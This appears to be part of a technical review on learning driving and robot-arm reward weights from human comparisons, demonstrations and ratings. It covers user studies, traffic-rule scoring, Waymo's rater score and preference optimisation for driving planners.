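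In the main study, ten students with at least a year of driving experience answered 20 questions of each type about a simulated car. The reward had seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and a preference for the right-hand lane. The researchers then planned the best trajectory for each participant's two sets of weights in ten test scenes. Participants chose the trajectory based on feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher for matching what they wanted, for whether they would ride in the car, and for balancing safety and efficiency.

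This is good evidence that feature questions help, and the study rightly tests the weights by planning new trajectories with them. But 20 two-part questions take more effort than 20 plain comparisons, so a fairer baseline would have used more than 20 comparisons. The paper also doesn't state whether the ten test scenes were among the 40 used to build the questions, so the result doesn't establish that the weights transfer to new scenes.

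People could skip the feature question if they were unsure. In simulations with one set of true weights, this option raised the probability the system assigned to weights close to the true ones from about 0.6 to 0.8. But when the system also accounted for possible skips when choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, their rule for choosing questions, interacts badly with the more realistic model of the user.

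### Weights that change with the traffic situation

A passenger may be happy to let another car merge, then lose patience when it dawdles in front of them. If they first choose to give way and later choose to overtake, a system with one fixed set of weights may treat one of the answers as a mistake. Work from 2019 in Basu's thesis instead gives the passenger two modes, such as cooperative and competitive, each with its own weights. What happens on the road affects which mode comes next:

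P(next mode is m) = exp(γ_m · φ(last clip)) / sum over both modes k of exp(γ_k · φ(last clip))

The numbers in γ describe how each feature of the last clip affects which mode the passenger is in. The system has to learn them along with the two sets of weights, so with five driving features it learns 15 numbers instead of five.

A single comparison can't reveal a change of mode, so each question has two stages. The person watches an opening clip, chooses between two continuations, and then chooses between two continuations of the one they picked. The system never observes the person's mode, so it calculates the probability of each choice by averaging over the possible modes, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a car has just cut in, and the passenger has a 0.7 probability of being competitive and a 0.3 probability of being cooperative. If a competitive passenger would choose to overtake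 90% of the time and a cooperative one 20% of the time, the probability of choosing to overtake is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

In simulations, learning the two modes and the changes between them took a very large number of answers, even though the simulated users never made mistakes. After 600 two-choice driving questions, the weight similarity was 0.84 for one mode and 0.74 for the other, and the same measure for the mode changes was 0.60. Choosing the questions actively clearly improved only the second mode, whose similarity was 0.62 with random questions.

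The researchers did not find two distinct modes in the study with real people. They first learned general weights from 50 questions and used them as the prior for each of ten participants. Each participant then watched an opening clip and rated five continuations by how much they would like to ride in the car. Two continuations were optimal for the participant's learned weights, two for altered versions of those weights, and one for random weights.

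People gave the highest ratings to the trajectories based on the learned weights. But each person's two sets of weights were nearly alike (their average rewards differed by 6% to 12%), and the ratings did not depend significantly on the mode. The study therefore supports the learned weights but not the idea that they change with the traffic. Basu suggests that lawful driving leaves little room for two different styles, and that the simulation did not evoke emotions, such as frustration, that would change someone's preferences.

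Even if people behave this way, one set of weights could produce the same switch as two if the planner had a feature for time lost behind a slow car.

### Ranking lawful trajectories above unlawful ones

Some drivers prefer to roll slowly past a stop sign, and a system that learns from their choices might do the same. In *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues build the traffic rules into the score so that no weights can rank an unlawful trajectory above a lawful one.

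They write each rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. Every condition has a margin, which is positive if the trajectory meets the condition and negative if it doesn't. For example, a car that stops 4 metres before a crossing has a margin of 4, and one that ends up half a metre onto it has a margin of −0.5. The score combines the margins using positive weights:

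score of "P and Q" = min(w₁ · margin of P, w₂ · margin of Q)

score of "always P" = minimum over time of w_t · (margin of P at time t)

For "eventually P", the score is the maximum over time instead. Positive weights never change the sign of a margin, so a trajectory that breaks the rule always scores below zero and one that satisfies it with a positive margin scores above zero.

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing, and the rule requires the car to stay short of the crossing and below a certain speed. With invented margins in metres and metres per second:

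| Trajectory | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early, approach fast | 4 | 1 | 1.0 | **0.8** |
| Stop late, approach slowly | 2 | 3 | **2.0** | 0.4 |
| Roll onto the crossing | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The weights determine which lawful trajectory ranks highest, but the unlawful one always ranks last. In an ordinary weighted sum with weights of (0.2, 1), rolling onto the crossing would score 2.9 and stopping early only 1.8.

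To learn the weights, the system tries 1,000 random sets of values between 0 and 1 and keeps the set that puts the most of the person's choices in the right order. Karagulle and colleagues prove that restricting the search to this range excludes no possible ranking of the answers. In the stop-sign scene, a more elaborate gradient-based method did slightly worse than this random search.

In the study, four people per scene compared 50 pairs of simulated trajectories, all lawful, at a stop sign or a pedestrian crossing. The system learned from 35 pairs and predicted people's preferences for the other 15, and the researchers repeated this with ten random splits. For the stop sign, they also tested whether each method would prefer a lawful trajectory to an unlawful one.

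| Method | Stop sign: choices predicted | Crossing: choices predicted | Lawful trajectory preferred, after training on lawful pairs only | Lawful trajectory preferred, after training with 50 unlawful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted traffic rules | 71% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic choice model | 58% | 78% | 17% | 94% |
| Support vector machine (a standard classifier) | 66% | 80% | 15% | 98% |

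The weighted rules predicted people's choices about as well as the other two methods, or better, and never ranked an unlawful trajectory above a lawful one. The other two usually did when they had learned only from lawful driving. A typical driving reward would probably have done better than these two, because their features were frequency components of the car's motion rather than quantities such as speed or distance to the stop line. All the test pairs came from the same two scenes, so the study doesn't test transfer to new ones.

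The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The formula has to capture the rule. If it says nothing about cyclists, the score won't protect them.
- The car has to measure and predict the relevant quantities correctly. If it fails to detect the pedestrian, a dangerous trajectory can get a positive score.
- Conditions that require an exact value, such as a speed of zero, need special treatment. Their margin can never be positive, so they would hide every other difference between lawful trajectories. Karagulle and colleagues replace them with a simple true-or-false signal.
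- The planner has to find a lawful trajectory. If every candidate breaks a rule, the learned weights decide which violation looks least bad, although they come from choices between lawful trajectories.

A planner that discards unlawful candidates before scoring them would provide much the same protection with any reward. The weighted rules have the advantage of expressing both the law and the preference in one formula, which engineers can use with existing methods for building controllers that provably satisfy such formulas. Karagulle and colleagues did not build such a controller or let a planner drive with the learned weights. They also report that even 50 pairs could overwhelm participants, so they plan to choose the pairs actively.

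### Weights learned from driving

In the studies that put learned weights into a full vehicle planner, the weights came from recordings of human driving, not comparisons. The Volkswagen planner of Rosbach and colleagues uses a single reward for lane keeping, lane changes, swerving and emergency stops, so the weights affect every manoeuvre. Its learned weights outperformed those an expert had tuned by hand, but only barely on a curvy road.

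The expert-tuned baseline used one set of weights for general driving, while the algorithm learned a separate set for each type of road, so some of the improvement may come from specialisation. Rosbach and colleagues present these separate sets as a way to make a linear reward work in more environments. The separate sets are also a sign that one set of weights did not transfer fully from straight to curvy roads. A car with several sets must recognise which one applies, and switching between them could change the ride abruptly.

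The learned weights also depend on the planner that produced the candidate trajectories. The algorithm can't learn from the human's exact path, so it uses the closest trajectories the planner can produce. These were 7% closer to the human's drive when the planner started with the expert's weights than when it started with random weights. Weights learned for one planner may therefore need adjusting for another, even in the same car.

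Rosbach and colleagues mention real-world tests among the reasons for preferring learned weights, but all the figures they report come from replayed recordings. After each planning cycle, the replay put the car back where the human driver had been. In an open-loop test like this, errors don't carry over from one cycle to the next, so a small error that would slowly push a real car towards the kerb disappears at every reset. The tests used separate stretches of road from the training, but no passenger rated the result.

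In a study at Mitsubishi Electric, the planner controlled a car, but only in simulation. Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*, recorded four drivers, one with professional test-driving training, on a two-lane oval track for 15 minutes alone and 15 minutes among seven slower cars. The target speed was 50 kilometres per hour.

The planner has four goals: stay in the middle of the lane, hold the target speed, limit acceleration and keep a safe distance. Each goal has a tolerance for deviations instead of a weight, and a small tolerance works like a large weight. The tolerances can also be linked. For example, a driver may be more willing to give up speed when there is traffic ahead. The method also estimates a few values that are not weights, such as the shortest distance each driver keeps from other cars. This was 13.6 metres for the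 most cautious driver and 5.9 metres for the test driver.

On the original track, each planner's speed and sideways acceleration were mostly close to those of its driver. However, three of the drivers averaged more than the target speed on the straights, while the planners almost never exceeded it. The test driver's planner also took turns at a steadier speed and with less sideways acceleration than the driver did. The planner's structure therefore limits which habits it copies, and engineers can use this to prevent it from copying bad ones.

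Menner and colleagues then used the learned settings in new scenes. When two slow cars blocked both lanes, the cautious driver's planner slowed down early and changed lanes gently, while the test driver's planner braked later and turned more sharply. They also tried circular tracks of different sizes:

| Radius of the circle | Planner 1 | Planner 2 (cautious driver) | Planner 3 (test driver) | Planner 4 |
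|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 13.1 m/s | 11.4 m/s | 13.8 m/s | 12.7 m/s |
| 100 m | 10.9 m/s | 8.2 m/s | 13.7 m/s | 9.9 m/s |
| 50 m | 9.3 m/s | 6.6 m/s | 13.5 m/s | 8.1 m/s |
| 25 m | 7.6 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 12.8 m/s | 6.3 m/s |

The planners kept their individual driving styles, and all of them slowed down for tighter circles. Menner and colleagues conclude that the planners generalise well, but they report no human driving on the circles for comparison, and one result looks wrong for a human. At the target speed of 13.9 metres per second, a 500-metre circle produces a sideways acceleration of only 0.39 metres per second squared. The cautious driver's planner slowed down by 18% on this circle, although that driver's estimated limit was 1.49. A person would probably hardly notice such a bend, so the settings may have transferred less well than the table suggests.

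Menner and colleagues expect a motorway to need different settings, where people change lanes more slowly and hold a steadier speed. This is consistent with the Volkswagen study, which has separate weights for straight and curvy roads.

A follow-up, *Inverse Learning for Data-driven Calibration of Model-based Statistical Path Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020), used five drivers in a simulator and addressed how a production car could learn such settings. The planner starts with values that suit drivers in general and gradually adjusts them to the individual driver as data accumulate. One version updates only a few numbers after each measurement, so the computation doesn't grow with the amount of driving. Nobody has to divide the recordings into manoeuvres first.

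These studies show that a planner can use learned weights while keeping its own safety limits, and that the weights produce recognisably different driving. But they measure success by how closely the planner's driving matches the driver's, and the 2017 experiment found that many passengers want something else. Comparisons could show what passengers like, and a planner could use the resulting weights in the same way.

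### Road tests of comparison-learned weights

Road tests of weights learned from comparisons are still scarce. Participants in the studies by Basu and colleagues and by Karagulle and colleagues judged simulated trajectories, as did the 22 people who answered questions during simulated highway drives in 2023. Recent work on tuning MPC planners uses planning methods closer to those in real vehicles, but its passengers are no more realistic. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, for example, a program chose between the rides in place of a passenger.

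Mo and colleagues also used invented passengers, and their results show why weights learned from real passengers would be hard to interpret. For a passenger called Bob, the system put the largest weight on motion sickness when his susceptibility was low or medium, but put most of the weight on speed and acceleration when it was high. Acceleration causes motion sickness, so a penalty on either can explain similar choices between rides, and the shift doesn't mean that the more susceptible Bob cared less about feeling sick. The different weights could still lead to quite different driving on a road where acceleration and sickness are less closely linked, such as one with long, gentle bends.

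To discover such an error with real passengers, researchers would have to drive them on the new road and ask them about the ride. Fair comparisons are also hard in real traffic, because the same situation rarely occurs twice. If a passenger prefers one overtake to another, the reason may be the oncoming car rather than the reward weights. A test track with scripted traffic would solve this problem, but passengers would know that the traffic was scripted.

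## Studies with people teaching robot arms

Transfer is easier to test on a real robot arm than on a real car. Researchers can have an arm carry the same cup past the same laptop as often as they like, then move the laptop and check whether people still approve of the movement.

### Household chores and grocery checkout

Jain and colleagues first tested coactive learning on 16 grocery-checkout tasks with Baxter, a robot with two seven-jointed arms. In coactive learning, people make small improvements to the robot's proposals. In 2016, they added 35 household tasks with a similar robot, the PR2. People could click on a better trajectory in the robot's list or move one point of the path. Baxter's arm becomes almost weightless when someone holds its wrist, so people moved the point by pushing the arm. The PR2 doesn't have this feature, so people dragged the point on a screen.

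Clicking helps only if the robot's list contains a better path than its top choice. On harder tasks, people relied more on moving points on the path.

People first watched the proposals in a simulator because the early ones could be far from what they wanted. In one example, the untrained robot planned to carry a bowl of water over a person, and it needed six corrections before it chose an acceptable route.

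Jain and colleagues designed the features to apply to unfamiliar objects. The system describes each object by properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. It then learns separate weights for each pair of properties:

object score = sum over nearby points of the path, objects and pairs (p, q) of w_pq · φ(point, object)

Here p is a property of the object nearby and q is a property of the object in the robot's hand. The four features in φ are the distance to the nearby object in three directions and whether it lies directly below. If someone steers a bowl of water away from a laptop, the weights for carrying liquids near electronics change, so the robot will also tend to keep a cup of tea away from a phone. But a laptop also counts as fragile, so the same correction may make the robot avoid a glass table unnecessarily until someone corrects that too.

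Another 75 features describe the arm's posture, how the carried object tilts and shakes, and its distance from surrounding surfaces. The researchers assumed the robot already had data on every object's properties.

To measure the results, experts rated 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5. The table shows the rating of the robot's top choice as a share of the highest rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback. This measure is much like relative reward, with the experts' ratings in place of the true reward.

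| Method, without earlier training | Checkout (Baxter) | Household (PR2) |
|---|---|---|
| Path planner that ignores preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Planner with hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats each correction as the ideal trajectory | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |

To test transfer, the researchers trained the system on other tasks and then changed the object, the surroundings or both. In all three cases, it ranked trajectories better from the start than an untrained system did. The new task was harder when both changed than when only one did. As people gave more feedback on the new task, the untrained system caught up.

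A program trained directly on the experts' ratings at first did better on new tasks than the coactive system, which needed about five corrections to overtake it. This suggests that more feedback on the earlier tasks would have improved the coactive system's first proposals on new ones.

In a user study, five students trained Baxter and two trained the PR2, on ten tasks each. They needed about three clicks and two path corrections per task, and the checkout tasks took an average of 5.5 minutes each. The students also rated their own trajectories and those taught by other participants. On Baxter, these two ratings differed by an average of 0.6 points, but two of the five users rated other people's trajectories higher than their own. This offers little support for learning separate weights for each person, though five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

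### Demonstrations followed by comparisons

In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues asked 15 people to train a Fetch robot's seven-jointed arm. The arm had to bring its gripper close to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 comparisons, which the system chose by volume removal. These two amounts of input had produced similarly accurate weights in simulation.

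The researchers then changed the scene. For each learned reward, they trained a program in simulation and ran three of its movements on the real arm. People significantly favoured the system that used comparisons, both for how well the robot did the task and as the one they would use again.

Demonstrations alone often failed badly. In several cases they led to too much weight on avoiding the block, and when the block was closer to the robot than in training, the arm did not even try to reach the goal. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

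| Scene | Movement | Closeness to goal | Distance from block | Score with true weights (0.7, 0.3) | Score with learned weights (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Reach for the goal | 1.0 | 0.6 | **0.88** | **0.76** |
| Training | Keep away | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Block moved | Reach for the goal | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.76** | 0.52 |
| Block moved | Keep away | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | **0.62** |

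Both sets of weights make the arm reach for the goal in the training scene, so a test there would not have revealed the error.

The test is somewhat unfair to demonstrations, because people had to steer the arm with a keyboard, which many found difficult. Palan and colleagues suggest that comparisons may work better with poorly chosen features and too little variety in training, but they did not test this rigorously. In later simulations, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) found that the method had trouble interpreting people's feedback when the robot lacked a relevant feature.

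People did not rate the system with comparisons as significantly easier to use. The system took about 45 seconds to produce each question, so 15 questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting. One participant also found it hard to work out what the questions were about.

### Making the questions easier to answer

Bıyık and colleagues used the same kind of arm to test whether questions chosen by information gain are easier to answer. Twelve people each answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, without knowing which were which. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier, as did 15 people who answered questions about simulated driving and a ball-tossing robot.

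These 15 people also preferred the final trajectory based on information gain. The researchers left the Fetch out of this test because computing the arm's best trajectory took too long. For the arm, the study therefore shows that the questions were easier, but not that they led to better movements.

Another way to make questions easier is to tell people what the robot is trying to find out. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes two further studies with a Fetch arm, in which the robot chose some questions partly to show people what it had learned so far. Merker and colleagues' system does this more directly, by naming the feature it is unsure about and asking people to focus on it.

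A study with 12 people and a simulated arm that carries coffee tested two changes, a corrected prior and questions that came with explanations. Participants learned what the robot should do, such as staying away from the laptop, and answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions, which covered every combination of the usual or corrected prior and questions with or without explanations. The corrected prior and the explanations each led to significantly better learned rewards, and the two worked especially well together. However, the researchers gave the system the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study doesn't show what happens when the system explains the wrong feature.

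People found that questions with explanations were easier and took less work, but they did not significantly prefer them overall. Some disliked having to focus on one feature, and one participant was unsure how much to prioritize it over the other features.

Merker and colleagues also compared their participants' workload with that of 12 other people who had guided an arm by hand in an earlier study. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons, at 17.4 against 24.2, but not statistically significantly so. Comparisons evidently save people physical effort, but it is less clear that they save mental effort.

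### Separate weights for path and speed

Guiding an arm by hand can still be quick if people don't have to show everything at once. *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (2023) describes a system for a seven-jointed Franka arm that lets people demonstrate the path and the speed separately. After each demonstration, it updates the weights as in coactive learning, with the demonstration as the improved trajectory and a learning rate that limits each change. The researchers chose four features that apply to most tasks in which an arm carries something past an obstacle:

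- height above the table
- distance from the obstacle
- the side on which the arm passes the obstacle
- speed, with separate weights near the obstacle and farther away

The planner finds the best path first and then the best speed along it. Optimising both together had side effects. A reward for high speed led to longer paths, and a reward for being in a certain place made the arm slow down there, because staying longer earned more reward.

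Fourteen people used the system to teach the arm to move tomatoes around an obstacle. In the first experiment, they chose their own preferences, demonstrated them in one scene and judged the robot's plans in two others. Most were satisfied with the new plans without demonstrating again. On average, they spent 16.5 seconds guiding the arm. One person had to give feedback three times in the first scene because the system failed to capture how high they wanted the arm to move.

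In the second experiment, every participant taught the same three path preferences: pass on the side nearer the robot, stay far from the obstacle and keep high above the table. The system learned from the first scene for half of the participants and from the third for the rest. In each scene, people rated its trajectories higher than two alternatives, but these were easy to beat because each left out one of the three preferences by design. A harder test would have included trajectories based on another person's demonstrations.

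The evidence for transferring speed preferences is weaker. Optimising the speed could take up to three minutes, so the first experiment used a simplified method, and the second left speed out. The system also penalised collisions, but weighed that penalty against people's preferences. If someone strongly preferred the arm to stay close to an object, the best-scoring trajectory could briefly hit it. A hard limit, like those in many driving planners, would prevent this.

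### Reward models for many robots and tasks

Researchers have also tried to learn rewards that work for unfamiliar tasks without new input from a user. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) took a four-billion-parameter model already trained to process images and text, and trained it further on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. The resulting model takes a video and a written instruction, and estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task at each moment.

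Part of the training consists of predicting which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. No person answered these comparisons. The researchers generated the answers automatically, using three rules:

- A successful attempt beats a failed one, and more progress beats less.
- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different task.
- A normal video beats one in which part of the movement runs backwards.

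The test used 976 new trajectories from three institutions. They covered six kinds of body, including human hands and several robots, and three of the six were absent from the training data. The score measures how well the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A version trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The best earlier model scored 0.50. If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means the model orders about 82% of pairs correctly.

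The reward also helped a real arm learn. With up to 45 minutes of practice, the arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using an earlier reward model. On a two-stage task, its success rate rose from 20% to 70%, while the earlier model brought no improvement.

This is much broader transfer than moving a block on a table, but it concerns whether the robot completes the task, not how people want it to move. The model can learn that a marker belongs in a holder without learning whether someone minds the arm passing close to their face. It also reduces every video to eight frames, regardless of length, so fast and slow versions of the same movement give it almost the same input. A planner would still need separate weights for speed and comfort.

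*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) deals more directly with how a robot moves. In one task with a Franka arm, the people comparing its attempts named the qualities that mattered to them: speed, smoothness, cleanliness, how well the robot arranged the food and whether it damaged the toast. Letting people name the qualities reduces the risk that engineers leave out an important feature, although people can only name qualities they notice.

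Tung and colleagues also ran the rewards from their 2026 user study on physical robots, but their accuracy figures don't come from these runs.

### How arms differ from cars

Bıyık and colleagues used the same learning method for a simulated car and the Fetch arm, but with mostly different features. For the car, they measured its distance from the lane centre, speed, heading and closest distance to another vehicle. For the arm, they measured the gripper's distance from the goal, height above the table and distance from a block. Both sets include distance from an obstacle, but it is an average over the whole movement for the arm and a minimum over the drive for the car, so the weight learned for one doesn't carry over to the other.

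Speed and smoothness matter for both cars and robot arms, but keeping a cup level applies only to the arm and staying in a lane only to the car. The obstacles also differ, since the block on the table stays still while another driver may brake or speed up in response to the car. A weight on distance that works well for avoiding the block has therefore not been tested against other drivers' reactions, which are the main difficulty of traffic.

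People teaching a robot arm can take their time because the arm can pause while they decide. Since a moving car can't pause mid-manoeuvre, questions for a passenger have to come before or after it, unless the passenger can answer almost at once.

When a robot arm's proposed motion is bad, the person teaching it usually spends a few seconds watching it in simulation, which shows most of what they would see if the real arm moved. A video of a car ride leaves out the braking and turning that a passenger would feel, and a real ride exposes the passenger to the mistake. This difference between arms and cars is smaller when the arm carries a knife near someone.

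Merker and colleagues showed all their comparisons in simulation because it is unsafe to let a real arm carry out arbitrary trajectories. A safety filter could remove the dangerous ones, but they warn that rewards learned only from acceptable behaviour tend to score unacceptable behaviour too highly. Likewise, if a passenger only compared rides that a safety system had approved, their answers would reveal little about how much they dislike a near miss, so the planner would still need its safety limits when it used the learned weights.

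## Human ratings of recorded driving and planners trained on them

People can watch a recording of real traffic and rate several ways the car could continue from there. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has collected such ratings for nearly 2,000 rare scenes. Researchers use these ratings to compare planners and, increasingly, to train them. Most of these planners are neural networks that turn camera images directly into a trajectory, so they contain no reward weights that an engineer could read or change.

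### How Waymo chose and rated the scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each. Some come from Waymo vehicles driving themselves and others from vehicles driven by a person. To find rare events, the researchers searched driving logs for situations such as an animal on the road, a cyclist losing control or a car cutting in aggressively. In a trial on 6.4 million miles, the automatic search kept 0.1% of the miles. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total.

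The dataset has 2,037 scenes for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Waymo has published ratings only for the validation scenes, so researchers must submit their plans to get a test score. Some cities appear only in the test scenes.

For each rated scene, a rater first picks the moment when the event becomes visible and the car starts to respond. A prediction model then proposes up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds. Software narrows these down to a varied set, usually fewer than 12, and the rater picks three. At least one must be good driving, while the others should show different and possibly worse behaviour. Each trajectory starts with 10 points:

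- Raters deduct 2 points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time.
- They deduct 1 point for unnecessary braking and 1 for inefficient driving, such as hesitation.

Raters can deduct more points if several problems occur together. The best trajectory in every scene gets at least 6, the minimum for driving that counts as safe and feasible.

These deductions are a small set of reward weights. The deduction for reacting too late equals those for needless braking and hesitation combined. The same deductions apply to every scene, so the ratings reflect a common standard of good driving rather than what a particular passenger would enjoy.

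Point deductions also allow trade-offs that a strict order of priorities would rule out. If obeying the law always came before efficiency, a lawful trajectory would rank above an unlawful one however much the car hesitated. The Reasonable Crowd dataset of 2021 was an earlier test of whether explicit rules and priorities can predict which drives people choose. If they can, a short, readable list of rules may be enough to represent much of what people want.

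### How three ratings produce a score for any plan

A new plan will rarely match a rated trajectory exactly. The rater feedback score therefore compares the car's planned position with each rated trajectory after three and five seconds:

score against one trajectory = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

The value of d is the larger of two ratios, the error along the road divided by the allowed error in that direction, and the same ratio for the sideways error. If the rated trajectory starts at 11 metres per second or more, the allowed errors are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five seconds. They shrink at lower starting speeds, to half these values at walking pace.

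A plan within the allowed errors gets the full rating. At each of the two moments, only the highest of the three scores counts. The final score is the average of these two scores, with a minimum of 4, so it lies between 4 and 10.

Suppose raters gave 10 points to waiting behind the tractor and then overtaking. A new plan stays close to that trajectory for three seconds but is 9 metres ahead of it after five. Then d is 1.25 and the second score is 10 × 0.1^0.25, or 5.6. If neither of the other two trajectories gives a higher score, the final score is 7.8.

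The allowed errors are large for some purposes. If the top-rated trajectory ends 10 metres behind a lorry, a plan that ends 3 metres behind it can get the same score. The car could also brake and accelerate sharply between the two moments without losing points. Because of the minimum score of 4, a plan that hits a pedestrian can score the same as a sensible plan that no rater considered.

To validate the score, Xu and colleagues improved a simple planner in three steps that should help with rare scenes: training on such scenes, adding cameras, and sampling several plans. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.22, then 7.30, then 7.39. This is reassuring, but it would have been more direct to have people rate the new plans and compare their ratings with the calculated scores.

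The usual alternative to the rater score is the average distance between a plan and the recorded drive. Across 19 submissions to Waymo's 2025 competition, this distance correlated only mildly with the rater score. That makes sense, because a scene may allow several good manoeuvres and the recording shows just one.

### The best scores in late 2026

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the highest published test score, 8.135. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes in images and text and produces actions. The next best scores in the paper's comparison are 8.079 for DriveMA-4B, 8.046 for NTR and 8.043 for RAP. In November 2026, *SWIFT* (2026) reported 8.005 and *NativeDrive* (2026) reported 7.86 for a planner trained without reinforcement learning. The best score in the 2025 competition was 7.99, so progress on this scale has been slow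 since then.

One reason may be that scores have little room left to improve. On the validation scenes, the drives that Waymo recorded score only 8.13. Several planners now score higher on all or most of the same scenes, including *SWIFT* with 8.27. This doesn't make them better drivers than the person or software that drove the recorded cars. A planner can gain points by choosing the manoeuvre raters liked best, even if it drives less smoothly, and it never has to deal with the consequences of its plan.

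Seo and Joa's result is also a test of transfer between vehicles. They used Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model trained with different cameras on a different car, and left the network unchanged. Fixed conversion rules adapted Waymo's images to the model and the model's plans to Waymo's vehicle. This setup scored 8.24 on 358 validation scenes. Adding a small controller trained on another 120 rated scenes raised the score to 8.30, so most of the performance came from the model's earlier training rather than from the human ratings.

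### Using the ratings as a reward

The rater score can also serve directly as a training reward. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, first trained a network with three billion parameters to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. They then used the 479 rated validation scenes for reinforcement learning. For each scene, the network produced eight plans, and training made those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely:

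advantage of a plan = (its score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight scores

This raised the test score from 7.91 to 7.99. The score also improved in a separate experiment, where the researchers trained on 416 of the rated scenes and tested on the other 63. Ratings of a few hundred scenes can therefore improve a planner's choices in scenes left out of training, at least when they come from the same collection.

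Imitation made a much larger difference. Before any training on driving, the network scored 5.59 on Waymo's American validation scenes. After training on Japanese driving alone, it scored 7.74, even though cars drive on the left in Japan. Adding Waymo's training scenes raised the score to 8.12.

Xu and colleagues compare this planner with AutoVLA, which based its reward on distance from the recorded drive and scored only 7.56 on the test. They attribute much of the gap to the choice of reward. That is plausible, but the two systems also learned from different data.

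### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers introduced for language models in 2023, learns from comparisons without first estimating a reward. It needs a planner that can give the probability of any trajectory. Training keeps a frozen copy of the original planner and adjusts the other copy to make preferred trajectories more likely relative to rejected ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability:

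P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]))

π is the probability under the planner in training and π₀ the probability under the frozen copy. This is the logistic choice model again, with the change in a trajectory's log probability in place of its reward. A larger β means that a smaller change in the planner's probabilities is enough to fit the same answer.

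Suppose the original planner overtakes the tractor at once with probability 0.5 and waits before overtaking with probability 0.2. A person prefers waiting. The two copies of the planner start out identical, so P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training then lowers the probability of overtaking at once to 0.3 and raises the probability of waiting to 0.4. With β = 1, P rises to 0.77 and the loss falls to 0.26. The planner now waits more often, but training on the person's preference hasn't produced a weight on clearance or progress that could be used elsewhere.

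The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two trajectories change relative to each other. If the probability of waiting fell to 0.15 and the probability of overtaking at once fell to 0.1, P would be 0.79. The loss would be even lower than before, although the planner would wait less often than it did originally. Most of the probability would have moved to trajectories that the person never saw. This is why it helps to combine DPO with imitation of good trajectories.

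The choice of pairs matters as much here as it does for learning weights. Yang and colleagues note that pairs without a meaningful trade-off, for example between comfort and safety, may improve the planner very little. Some systems build pairs from moments when a human driver took over, and others combine similarity to human driving with safety rules.

### Preferences from a vision-language model

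*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) gets its preferences from a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The planner, a network that Waymo had trained to predict traffic, generates 12 trajectories for its own car in each scene. Gemini receives camera images from the last few seconds, a top-down drawing of each trajectory, and the car's speed and route. It describes the scene, identifies important objects and risks, and then picks one trajectory as the best. Pairing that choice with each of the other 11 gives 11 comparisons per scene for DPO.

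The researchers tested the resulting planners against human ratings on the validation scenes:

| Training | Rater score |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 7.29 |
| Gemini's preferences only | 7.44 |
| Imitation of the top-rated human choices | 7.84 |
| Imitation plus human preferences | 8.01 |
| Imitation plus Gemini's preferences | 8.16 |

The final planner scored 11.94% higher than the original and 4.07% higher than the one trained only by imitation. As with relative reward, these percentages depend on where the scale starts. Measured from the lowest possible score of 4, the gains would be 26% and 8%. The total gain was 0.87 points, of which imitation alone provided 0.55.

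Without imitation, training on Gemini's preferences raised the planner's score by only 0.15 points, and its average distance from the top-rated trajectory grew from about 3.1 to 3.8 metres. This fits the weakness of DPO described above, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

The planner trained on Gemini's preferences scored higher than the one trained on human preferences. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that 11 systematic comparisons per scene are more informative than the three that human ratings provide. The higher score doesn't show that Gemini judges driving better than people do. A fairer test would have given both methods the same number of comparisons.

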